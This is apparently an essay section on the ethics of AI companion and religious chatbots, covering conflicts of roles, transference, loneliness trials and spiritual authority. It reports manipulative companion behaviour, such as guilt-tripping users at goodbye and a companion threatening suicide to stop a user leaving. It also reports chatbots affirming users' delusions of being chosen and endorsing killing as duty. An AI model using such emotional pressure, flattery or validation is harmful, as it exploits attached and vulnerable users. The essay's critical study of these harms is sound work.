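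A company may use the same conversation to train its next model. In 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude users whether it could train new models on their chats. Psychologists face a similar question when they want to write about a client, and the APA code requires them to disguise the person, get consent or have legal authority. Consent is a reasonable standard for training too, but people usually give it in a settings menu, before they know what they will confide.

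Personal agents can also spend the user's money. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts the user connects. Suppose a man tells an agent like this that his marriage is in trouble and asks it to book a weekend away. A purchasing agent should find him a good price, but a confidant might suggest he first ask his wife whether she wants to go. If the company earned a commission from hotels, it would profit when the agent skipped that suggestion.

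### A bereavement at one in the morning

In an invented case, a woman whose mother died three weeks ago can't sleep. At one in the morning she tells a companion app that she agreed to end her mother's treatment, and asks whether that was wrong. After half an hour of messages, the app tells her she has reached the free limit. It says that for a monthly fee they can keep talking and it will remember everything she says about her mother. The company also shows advertisements and trains its models on users' chats.

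| Role | What it demands | Where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Keep her company and take her side | A counsellor sometimes has to question her account |
| Counsellor | Help her grieve until she no longer needs help | The seller earns more if she goes on needing it |
| Moral guide | Give an honest answer about the decision | A friend wants to tell her at once that she did nothing wrong |
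| Seller | Persuade her to upgrade | The offer works best when she is most upset |
| Data collector | Record the death, the decision and the family's reaction | She confides as if to a friend and may forget that a company is keeping a record |
| Advertiser | Find products she might buy | The counsellor knows exactly where she is vulnerable |
| Trainer | Learn which replies she likes | A reply that soothes her tonight may not help her recover |

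The roles of friend, counsellor and moral guide can be reconciled. A wise aunt might fill all three in one phone call, reassuring a grieving woman first and leaving the harder conversation for another day. The real problem arises when the app is also selling something to its user. Its designers could foresee that a grieving person would pay to avoid losing the only listener available late at night, and standard 3.05 of the APA Ethics Code tells psychologists to avoid that kind of risk. Careful wording by the chatbot would do little to reduce this risk, since a tactful conversation would make the offer more persuasive.

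The half-hour limit on free use is defensible. The company could argue that computing costs money and that half an hour of free companionship is better than none. Therapists also end sessions while clients are in tears, and Koocher and Keith-Spiegel advise against giving a distraught client extra time unless it is an emergency, because she may come to feel entitled to it. But a therapist who ended the session and then offered to sell the client another half-hour at the door would be using the client's distress to make a sale. Explaining the same subscription when the user installed the app would raise much less concern.

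Gottlieb's test for a second role supports this judgement. The test is based on how much power the professional has, how long the relationship lasts and how clearly it ends. If at least two of these indicate danger, the professional shouldn't consider a second role. When someone confides in an AI companion every night for months, the relationship has no agreed ending and may last for years, so it fails on duration and termination even if we doubt that the companion has much power.

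Gottlieb allows a professional to add a close relationship to a slight one, as when a psychologist treats a child whose mother once attended his lecture. A defender of the company might argue that this applies here, because the user was a customer before she began confiding in the AI. But the lecture was over before the treatment began, whereas the company is still selling to the user while she confides in its AI.

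Asking for her consent wouldn't settle the matter either. Gottlieb's procedure requires the professional to explain the possible conflict and give the client time to think. If the client can't recognise the problem or won't consider it, the professional treats them as at risk and refuses the second role. A payment screen at one in the morning doesn't explain the conflict or give her much time to think.

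### Do companies owe their users loyalty?

One legal response is to give technology companies some of a doctor's duties. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, proposes that the law treat many online companies as "information fiduciaries", with special duties concerning what they learn about their users. Clients must trust doctors and lawyers, who encourage that trust, because they lack the knowledge to monitor them. Balkin, a law professor, argues that online companies are in a similar position because they encourage people to trust them while keeping their operations secret. The duties could be narrower than a doctor's and would depend on the kind of trust a company invites. On that principle, a company that sells a caring companion should owe its users more than a company that sells spreadsheet software.

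The legal scholars Khan and Pozen reply in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the proposal would divide a company's loyalties. Directors of a public company already have fiduciary duties to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. Their main example is Facebook. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first, and Khan and Pozen can't see how it could do so without giving up behavioural advertising.

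Khan and Pozen also think the comparison with doctors fails. A doctor needs private facts to give expert judgement about one patient, while Facebook collects them as a condition of access to its network. Most Facebook users don't know that it classifies their interests and traits, so their consent means little. Khan and Pozen worry that a fiduciary law would draw attention away from the business model and market dominance that cause much of the harm.

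Tuch answers the argument about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The corporation would owe the duty to users, and its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Delaware, where these companies are incorporated, already requires directors to make the corporation obey the law even if breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock have shareholders and still act as fiduciaries when they advise investors. As for self-interest, Tuch thinks the temptation to serve oneself at a client's expense is often why the law imposes such duties.

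Tuch is persuasive on the legal conflict, but enforcement would be harder for companions than for investment advisers. A regulator can compare an adviser's recorded trades and prices with the market, but nobody has a similar record of what a disinterested companion would have told the grieving woman.

The comparison with doctors is stronger for companion AI than it was for Facebook. A chatbot responds to one person's situation, and it can't say much useful about the mother's death unless the daughter describes it. Many users also pay directly, so the company needn't depend on advertisers, although it still gains by keeping users subscribed. Khan and Pozen's point about consent applies just as strongly, since few users know how a company trains or adjusts the chatbot they confide in.

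Balkin's proposal centres on information, but Lange extends the duties to the design of the system. He argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour because they have undertaken to act for them. They do this by building a system that appears attentive and constant and that invites people to rely on it. Disclaimers in the terms of service don't necessarily cancel that undertaking. Lange thinks the argument covers a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal matters, but not necessarily a model that people run on their own computers.

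On this account, a developer's loyalties conflict whenever measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how it trains the system. The developer would have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. Like standard 3.05, this requirement applies before any harm occurs. It is also demanding, because most companies hope to satisfy their users, and a company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings may sincerely be trying to help them.

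These are proposals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* acknowledges that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. Scholars who favour such duties also have to explain what the duties would require, and *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) takes up that question for companies that hold personal data.

### When a second role is unavoidable

Professionals can't always keep to one role, as Zur points out about therapists in small towns and on military bases. Parish clergy counsel people they also lead in worship. If professionals refused to see anyone they knew, some people could be left without help.

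Borys and Pope found that therapists who lived and worked in the same small town were more tolerant of dual relationships than other therapists and had financial dealings with a larger share of their clients, but did not report significantly more social involvement with them. Living among clients may therefore force some roles on a therapist, such as being a customer at a client's shop, without leading to more dinners or parties with them.

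Professionals manage such overlaps mainly by discussing them. Gottlieb tells them to consult a colleague and then go through the possible conflict with the client. Under Standard 3.05, psychologists who have to serve in more than one role in a legal proceeding must explain what each role involves and how far confidentiality extends, both at the outset and again if anything changes. If an unforeseen, harmful overlap develops in any setting, psychologists must take reasonable steps to resolve it with the client's best interests in mind.

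General assistants have a good claim to similar tolerance when their role changes during a conversation. A woman who asks for a reading for her mother's funeral may end up confessing something about her mother's last week. Nobody can predict when this will happen, and a chatbot that refused to continue would leave her alone with what she had confessed. The chatbot can explain what it can help with, and its developer can plan for such changes of subject.

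The company more often chooses its roles. Someone has to pay for the computing, so selling is hard to avoid, but a company can decide whether to carry advertisements, whether to train its models on what users confide, and when to offer an upgrade. It also knows about these roles when the user does not. A shopkeeper in a small town knows that her therapist is one of her customers, but the woman with the companion app can't tell whether someone at the company worked out that one in the morning was the best time to ask for money.

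## Is attachment to a chatbot transference, and how can it be exploited?

An offer to keep talking works best on someone who has become attached to the app. Psychoanalysts attribute a patient's attachment to transference from earlier relationships and have a rule against exploiting that attachment. Researchers have not established that transference explains attachment to chatbots. The rule could apply even if transference is not the explanation, because the rule depends on who caused the attachment.

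### Freud on patients who fall in love

Freud (1915), in *Observations on Transference-Love*, discusses a woman who falls in love with her analyst. If they part, she still needs treatment, so she finds a second analyst and falls in love with him, and then the same thing happens with a third. Freud infers that the treatment produces her love, and that no analyst should attribute it to his own charm. He says the pattern occurs without fail, which is surely too strong, and he gives no figures.

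An analyst whose patient has fallen in love with him could tell her to suppress her feelings, but that would humiliate her and waste what the treatment had revealed. Freud compares it to summoning a spirit from the underworld and sending it back without asking it a question. If the analyst returned her love, she would repeat her old pattern in real life instead of coming to understand it. He could also say that he loves her while avoiding physical contact. Freud rejects this too, because treatment depends on truthfulness and an analyst who allows himself a little tenderness may go further than he intended.

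Companion apps often come close to this last option, since they declare love but can't act on it physically. One young woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it definitely would, and she concluded that it probably loved her.

Freud advises the analyst to let the patient's longing continue without satisfying it. The two of them try to understand it and trace it to its sources in her childhood. She can talk freely about what she wants because she can see that he will not act on it.

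According to Freud, analysts tell a patient who falls in love with them that her love isn't genuine, partly because it copies earlier loves. He then admits that all love does this, and that nobody has the right to call hers false. His rule that the analyst must not gain any personal advantage from her love rests on the analyst having evoked it by starting the treatment, not on the love being false. Even if she is willing, the whole responsibility is his. The temptation is considerable, since Freud had the impression that one "could obtain anything" from such love.

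Like an analyst, a company that designs a chatbot to be lovable evokes its users' feelings, but it does so more deliberately than most analysts do. Freud had heard of doctors who urged their patients to fall in love with them so that the treatment would progress, and he could hardly imagine anything more senseless.

But he thought that returning a patient's love was wrong partly because it would ruin her treatment, and someone who downloads a companion app for romance is not in treatment. His objection to taking advantage of the patient still applies. It forbids using her love to get something from her that she would not otherwise have given. It can't forbid all payment, since analysts charge fees.

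### What therapists do about transference

Gabbard, who introduced a 1993 reprint of Freud's paper, thought it was still the best treatment of its subject. He preferred to call the patient's feelings displaced rather than unreal, since modern analysts see transference as a mixture of a real relationship and the remains of an old one. He also distinguished two kinds of patient. Some feel attracted to the therapist but recognise that sex is not a reasonable goal, and they can usually discuss the attraction. Others pursue a sexual relationship and see nothing to analyse in their wish for one. The second kind is particularly common among patients with borderline personality disorder or a history of incest. Freud thought the analyst could only withdraw with some patients.

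Transference can also be hostile. Holohan and Fiske (2021), in *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person*, imagine a patient who gets on badly with her father and whose therapist has a haircut like his. She begins to distrust the therapist, complain about him and miss sessions, often without knowing why. If he took her complaints at face value, he might change his manner and achieve nothing. He needs to notice the pattern, raise it with her and help her see where it comes from. Cognitive behavioural therapists also discuss transference, but they give it less weight than psychoanalysts do.

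### Transference in the laboratory

Freud's evidence came from patients in analysis. The psychologist Susan Andersen and her colleagues looked for transference in ordinary life, and dropped Freud's assumption that sexual drives cause it. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* sets out their account, in which people keep knowledge about parents, partners and other important figures in memory. When they meet someone who resembles one of these figures, that knowledge comes to mind and affects how they see the new person.

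A typical experiment had two sessions. In the first, participants described somebody important to them, such as their mother. In the second, some time later, they read a description of a stranger that was partly based on what they had written. Other participants read a description based on someone else's mother.

In a memory test afterwards, people were more likely to falsely remember reading something about the stranger if it was true of their own mother. They also tended to like the stranger more if they loved the person they had described. The comparison group makes it unlikely that the descriptions simply appealed to everyone.

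These effects are much milder than falling in love with an analyst, and a short reading task can't show how long they last. But the experiments produced them without a therapist, using only written descriptions of a stranger, so the process doesn't seem to require that the stranger be human.

### The case for applying the concept to chatbots

Holohan and Fiske think patients may well develop transference towards a chatbot, though in a changed form. They draw on the theorist Karen Barad, who argues that a measuring instrument helps determine what an experimenter can find. Similarly, the consulting room, the weekly appointment and the therapist help produce transference. If a chatbot available at any hour replaces the therapist, the patient's feelings may still come from her past but attach to different things.

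Holohan and Fiske's main example is a patient who feels safe with a chatbot because it can't judge her. Her mother judges her constantly, and she has come to associate judgement with authority. So she stops taking the chatbot seriously, even though she finds it comforting. A human therapist might work out what had happened. Holohan and Fiske ask whether a chatbot could ever tell that a change in a patient's attitude came from a resemblance to someone in her past.

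The example is hypothetical, and Holohan and Fiske say that nobody had yet studied transference in AI therapy. They quote users of early therapy bots, including one who loved Woebot and hoped they could be friends forever. That user's comment shows affection, but nothing links it to an earlier relationship, so it is weak evidence of transference. *Beyond humanism*, a later article that Holohan co-wrote, presents transference as an alternative to the view that chatbots deceive their users. That seems fair to the many users who know they are talking to a chatbot.

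*Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* notes that patients tend to treat an analyst as someone who knows the answers, and that an AI system fits this role easily. But analysts also use their own emotional reactions to work out what a patient is doing, and an AI system has none to examine. It might therefore attract transference without being able to handle it. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* proposes a separate concept for feelings that people project onto AI.

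### Rival explanations

Three other explanations don't depend on users transferring unresolved feelings about a parent. According to attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain infants' ties to their parents, people bond with particular individuals who reliably comfort them. A second explanation is that users form one-sided, or "parasocial", bonds with chatbots, as audiences do with television presenters and fictional characters. The simplest is that companies build chatbots to be warm and flattering, and most people like that.

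| Explanation | Source of the feeling | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Transference | The user's earlier relationships | Users react to the same chatbot in different ways that match their own histories, and react similarly to the next chatbot |
| Attachment | Reliable comfort from one source | Users turn to the chatbot when upset, miss it when they lose it and resist a substitute |
| One-sided bond | Familiarity with a character | The bond grows with exposure, even if the chatbot knows nothing about the user |
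| Response to design | Warmth and flattery | A warmer chatbot produces more attachment in most users, whatever their histories |

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of design directly. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and talked about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

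Participants who talked to a warm version of the chatbot were sadder when conversations ended than those who talked to a cold one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and very warm versions put some people off. This is good evidence that design causes part of the attachment, but the effect would probably be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary chatbot instead of a deliberately cold one.

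Design can't be the whole explanation, because sadness at the end of conversations also grew over the month among people using the cold versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. That fits attachment theory, although some participants may just have been sorry that the study was ending.

The evidence on one-sided bonds is mixed. As the one-sided account predicts, a model that could see a participant's earlier chats was no more engaging, likeable or helpful than one that couldn't. But a woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said she grew close to her companion because it learned about her.

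The experiment can't settle whether transference contributes, because an average over hundreds of people doesn't show whether each person's reaction followed from their own past. Some evidence suggests that users' needs affect how they respond. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends. But a desire for company isn't itself transference, which involves repeating an old relationship.

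Researchers could test for transference to chatbots by adapting Andersen's method. Some participants would get a chatbot with traits of their own parent, and others one with traits of another participant's parent. If the first group became more attached or more hostile, their own histories would be the likely cause.

The explanations are also compatible. A woman whose father never praised her might respond to a flattering chatbot as most people do, only more strongly. Which explanation is right makes little difference to Freud's rule. If the chatbot's design produces the attachment, the company is more clearly responsible for it than an analyst would be, since Freud thought that analysts could not avoid evoking love.

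### Do chatbots make people dependent or lonely?

In the best-known trial of emotional dependence on chatbots, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured emotional dependence by asking, for example, how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot. The team registered its main questions in advance, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

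The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences between the groups. The largest effect of voice on dependence, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, had a regression coefficient of −0.11. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of any assigned condition, whether voice or topic.

People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers took their starting levels into account. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and a bad month might have led someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to become lonelier. Dependence was low at the start, at 1.45 on the five-point scale, and average use was just over five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a companion for hours every night.

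Everyone in that study used a chatbot, so it could not show whether chatbots cause loneliness. A French experiment by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, tested this by asking one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 adults took part. The group that talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

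This is stronger evidence of harm than a link between heavy use and loneliness, because the trial randomly assigned people to have the conversations. But a trial of this size can detect effects too small for most people to notice. The control group also had no daily task, so we can't tell whether the AI caused the harm or whether thinking about personal problems every day would have done the same. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

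A smaller trial at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 300 new students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. The chatbot did improve students' mood, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). It also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy than the chatbot's. Caring for somebody else may be part of what relieves loneliness, which would explain why the chatbot helped less.

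Other results are weaker or null. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with a control group. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a spiral.

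So regular use probably doesn't cure loneliness for most people, and may make it slightly worse. The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret, because people can become attached to something without suffering for it. To tell the difference, Kirk and colleagues suggest a comparison with healthy human relationships, in which excitement fades while closeness and understanding deepen. In their trial, people found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People also felt less understood each week, yet they grew sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also appears in addiction. The changes were small, and four weeks is too short to know where they lead.

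### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to stop them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. The figure could exceed 50% among very long conversations, so the users who talk most are also the most likely to say goodbye.

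The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye, although the paper calls these "real farewells". The companions answered 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so early. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie, or wrote as if they could physically hold the user back.

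De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics work. The most effective replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is a maximum, and the baseline is presumably low, since most people who have said goodbye write little more.

People stayed out of curiosity, or because the reply annoyed them and they answered back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. A company that measured only the number of messages would count an angry reply as a success. The tactics also made participants more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially if the companion's messages were needy or coercive.

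Curiosity and annoyance can delay someone from leaving a chatbot they feel nothing for, so these experiments don't show that the apps exploit attachment in particular. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* comes closer to showing this. It reports interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, six of whom had ended them. One woman wanted to leave a Character.AI companion because it had become possessive, and it told her it would kill itself if she did. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the companion and based it on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the character's story and not from a plan to retain customers, but it put the same pressure on her either way.

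Other companions used gentler methods. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. A man tried to give up Kindroid but went back because its animated characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked. Another man complained to his companion that he was tired of studying. The reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately began asking what was worrying it.

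A therapist hopes that a client's life will improve enough to make therapy unnecessary. The companion presented his recovery as a threat to their relationship, which gave him a reason to feel guilty about getting better. Freud's rule forbids taking this kind of advantage, because it works only on someone who has become attached.

One woman's AI companion would angrily block her after an argument, and she had to win it back. Arguments quickly used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Even if nobody planned this, the company charged her to repair a quarrel that its product had prolonged.

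A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common any of this is, and the study relied partly on chat excerpts that the participants chose themselves. But several of the accounts come with screenshots, so they don't depend entirely on memory.

### Endings that the company chooses

Therapists plan for the end of treatment, which they call termination. Under the APA ethics code, psychologists must end therapy when a client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. They should normally discuss the ending with the client first and suggest other sources of help where appropriate. This gives the client time to be sad or angry about the loss while the therapist is still there to talk about it. Psychologists must also make reasonable plans for interruptions such as their own illness or death.

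AI relationships can end without such preparation. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed the erotic role-play that many users had built relationships around. Users reported reactions that De Freitas and colleagues compare to grief, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide hotline details. The app still worked, but some users felt that their partner had turned cold overnight, and the chatbot could not explain the change.

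Retiring a model can have a similar effect. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people with ChatGPT companions describe how updates disrupted their companions' behaviour. Some wrote instructions to bring back the old personality, and others moved the companion to another company's platform.

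These users worked to keep one particular companion, which suggests they wanted more than warmth, because any warm model should have provided that. Their behavior fits attachment theory better than the idea that users are simply responding to a chatbot's design. It could also fit transference, since a user who writes instructions for a companion may be recreating somebody they already had in mind.

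A company can have good reasons to remove a model. GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than its successor did, and a psychologist has a duty to end treatment that is harming a client. The comparison with therapy is therefore a reason to avoid sudden endings, but not to keep every model running. Advance notice also has a drawback, as the last week of the British trial suggests, because people who know a loss is coming may spend the remaining time dreading it. Therapists give notice anyway because they can use the time to help the client prepare. A company that only announces a date causes the dread without offering that help.

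A relationship that a user chose to end can also resume. The woman who deleted Replika after her exam logged back in several years later to look through her old chats for the interview study. Her companion said it had missed her and asked how she was.

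## What happens when an AI system gives spiritual advice?

People who confide in a companion app may become attached to it. If they also ask it for spiritual advice, some may believe the answer comes from God. That kind of belief gave Susan's pastor more power over her than a therapist would have had. Some chatbots openly claim religious authority by speaking as Jesus or Krishna. Others have reportedly encouraged users to believe they were chosen, though nobody seems to have measured how often. There is much less evidence that chatbots demand secrecy or turn people against other advisers, as abusive clergy do.

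### From search tools to simulated gods

All the major religions now have chatbots, according to Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026) by Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan, who interviewed 28 British religious leaders about AI. Individuals and organisations set up most of these chatbots without approval from religious leaders. The chatbots differ greatly in how much authority they claim.

Among AI spiritual advisers, search tools come with the smallest claim to authority. Brasch reports in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* that Longbeard's Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism using only a set of 27,000 documents connected to the church. The product is named after the church's teaching authority, but that authority belongs to the documents, which a Catholic who doubts an answer can read.

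Other assistants represent an institution. "Apostle Stephen" greets visitors to the website of the Redeemed Christian Church of God, which began in Nigeria and claims almost nine million members. Justin AI belongs to Catholic Answers, a conservative advocacy group in California. It started in 2024 as "Father Justin", who wore a priest's clothes, heard confessions and offered absolution. People soon complained about its answers, one of which reportedly allowed baptism with Gatorade. It lost its clerical title within two days, as Zheng et al. note, and is now presented as a lay theologian. The change gives users less reason to treat a mistake as a priest's ruling, though it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

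A digital copy of a spiritual teacher relies on the authority of a living person. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, built one from his books, social media and every sermon he has preached, so that his congregation could ask for advice when he was unavailable (Christianity Daily's *California Pastor Creates 24/7 Digital AI Version of Himself*). A church member who doubts the copy's advice can ask Lester himself. Better-known teachers have also made digital copies. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes an app that answers questions from the teachings of the Indian guru Sadhguru, and a "Digital Deepak" that draws on decades of talks by Deepak Chopra.

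Millions of people are listening to AI-generated figures who look like religious teachers, according to *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026). No congregation can dismiss these figures, and they have no former colleagues who can describe their past conduct.

Some products present a chatbot as a sacred figure. Jesus Interactive, which reached Google's app store in November 2026, has a Jesus avatar that speaks 94 languages with an Aramaic accent. Its makers say they constructed his face from the Shroud of Turin, and his answers come from the King James Bible and commentaries. *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom* (Rabey, 2026) reports that the company's president, Alizabeth James, previously worked in entertainment and real estate and has no specialised theological training. James calls the avatar "a devotional interface" and not a theological claim.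 On its home page, however, the company promises "Heaven at your fingertips" and invites visitors to bring their grief. GitaGPT, a free service that Vikas Sahu runs alongside a job building websites, offers advice from avatars of the Hindu god Krishna.

### Who asks, and why

Zheng et al. found in two studies of 695 American adults in 2025 that the more religious people were, the more often they asked chatbots for moral advice. Most of this link came from a general habit of seeking advice, since religious people also turned more often to sources that were neither AI nor religious. A smaller part came from a belief that AI has authority on moral questions. DeSteno, who worked on the studies, adds in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (2026) that the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the general habit.

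Each participant answered only once, so the studies can't show that religion causes people to consult AI. They also included only eight Muslims and seven Hindus who named a single faith. This is a serious gap because OpenAI found that 45% of religious requests to ChatGPT concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. Most of the survey evidence comes from a country and a religion that may not be typical of people who ask AI about religion.

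OpenAI concluded that people use AI to deepen their understanding of their faith, "not to replace it". A count of requests can't establish that, because someone who asks about a passage in Romans may be preparing for a Bible study group or may have stopped going to one.

Barna, a research company that studies Christians, reports in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* that one in three American adults said AI's spiritual guidance is as trustworthy as a pastor's. The share was 39% in Generation Z and 44% among millennials, so the view is not limited to the youngest adults. But a person who trusts neither pastors nor AI could also agree, so the figure may partly measure distrust of pastors.

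Nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, according to Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*, yet 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture and 72% that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. These answers seem to conflict, perhaps because respondents trust AI for themselves but worry about other people using it.

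In a smaller survey of readers of the magazine U.S. Catholic, 38% had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. 16% said they would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they would not tell a priest, pastor or mentor, while 63% strongly disagreed (Hunter (2026), in *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?*). A quarter said that using AI for spiritual questions had made them more likely to read the Bible or other spiritual books. If they had all asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality, they made up about two thirds of those who had. The readers chose to take part, so they don't represent Catholics in general, but their answers are some evidence that chatbots can lead people towards their religion.

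People who turn to chatbots often describe having had, or fearing, a bad experience with a human adviser. Bharath describes how Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, took her grieving sister to a prominent guru after Vaidyanathan's 27-year-old niece died in a car crash. The guru said the death was due to karma and the mother should use it to connect with her inner nature. The family then tried ChatGPT, which they found easier because they didn't feel judged. They have since found a kinder guru, but he has little time.

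Choi Gwang-jin, the head chaplain of a South Korean university, thinks young Christians ask AI first because asking a pastor exposes their ignorance and may get them judged. In Christian Daily International's *Young people are turning to AI more than pastors*, he says they are exhausted by wounded relationships rather than uninterested in people, and he expects them to return to a community that accepts them.

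Abuse by clergy may lead people to turn to chatbots. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, told Bharath that sex abuse scandals have fed a distrust of religious experts, so people tend to see chatbots as "less likely to do bad things". A chatbot can't assault anyone, which is a good reason for a woman who last confided in a pastor like Susan's to prefer one, but not a reason to think its advice is sound.

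Spiritual advice from an AI system can lead to the same dependence that companion apps produce. *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance, experts warn of emotional dependency* (Barone, 2026) covers a report on people who ask AI for guidance on relationships, morality, grief and the meaning of life.

### Speaking for God

Susan's pastor claimed God's approval for things he wanted. A chatbot that plays Krishna claims it for every answer, whatever the subject. According to a CBC News report that Fenton and Shannahan quote, several Hindu chatbots consistently answered that it is acceptable to kill someone if doing so is your *dharma*, or duty. Fenton and Shannahan tried such chatbots themselves and found that they sometimes justified violence on the same ground. (The CBC report names a GitaGPT, but more than one product may use that name, so it was not necessarily Sahu's.)

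The answer has a source in the Bhagavad Gita, where Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives because it is his duty. Hindu teachers have interpreted that passage for centuries, and many read the battle as a struggle within a person. A chatbot may give a user who is furious with his brother the passage without the interpretation. Bucar makes this objection to all such chatbots, arguing that a sacred text is "just words on a page" without a community that interprets it.

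Sahu trusts GitaGPT because he believes its answers come from the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked Bharath. A user who reasons the same way has no reason to doubt any reply, including one the model made up. Susan was in the same position, except that her pastor gained from her trust. Nobody gains when a chatbot tells an angry man that violence is his duty, so looking for a motive would not reveal the danger.

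General assistants don't normally claim to speak for God, but users can attribute that authority to them. The scholar Beth Singler points out in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that these systems have learned from religious and philosophical texts and can speak fluently in that style whenever a user prompts them to. DeSteno writes that people who believe in God are more inclined to accept AI as a source of divinely sanctioned knowledge, and that the reason is unclear.

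### Telling users that they are chosen

Susan's pastor told her that she was the answer to his prayers, which gave her a mission tied to him. Chatbots have reportedly given users missions as well. Miles Klee, who writes about AI and spirituality for Rolling Stone, told KQED about a man who told his wife that he had survived several near-death experiences and could save the universe. The man's chatbot had effectively told him that he was a chosen one, and Klee says AI tells many people this when their conversations go in that direction.

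Klee heard the story from the man's wife, and her husband might tell it differently. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected are stronger evidence that long conversations with chatbots can accompany delusions, but neither source can show how common the problem is.

Even a very low rate would produce a steady supply of cases. ChatGPT receives around 16 million requests a week about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Suppose that it affirmed a delusion in one of every 100,000:

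16,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 160 a week

At one in 1,000, the number would be 16,000 a week. Either rate would produce enough cases for a year of news articles, so we can infer almost nothing from the number of articles about which rate is closer to the truth. Nobody seems to have published a rate for religious delusions in particular. Older cases may also overstate the present danger, since newer models seem to reinforce delusions less.

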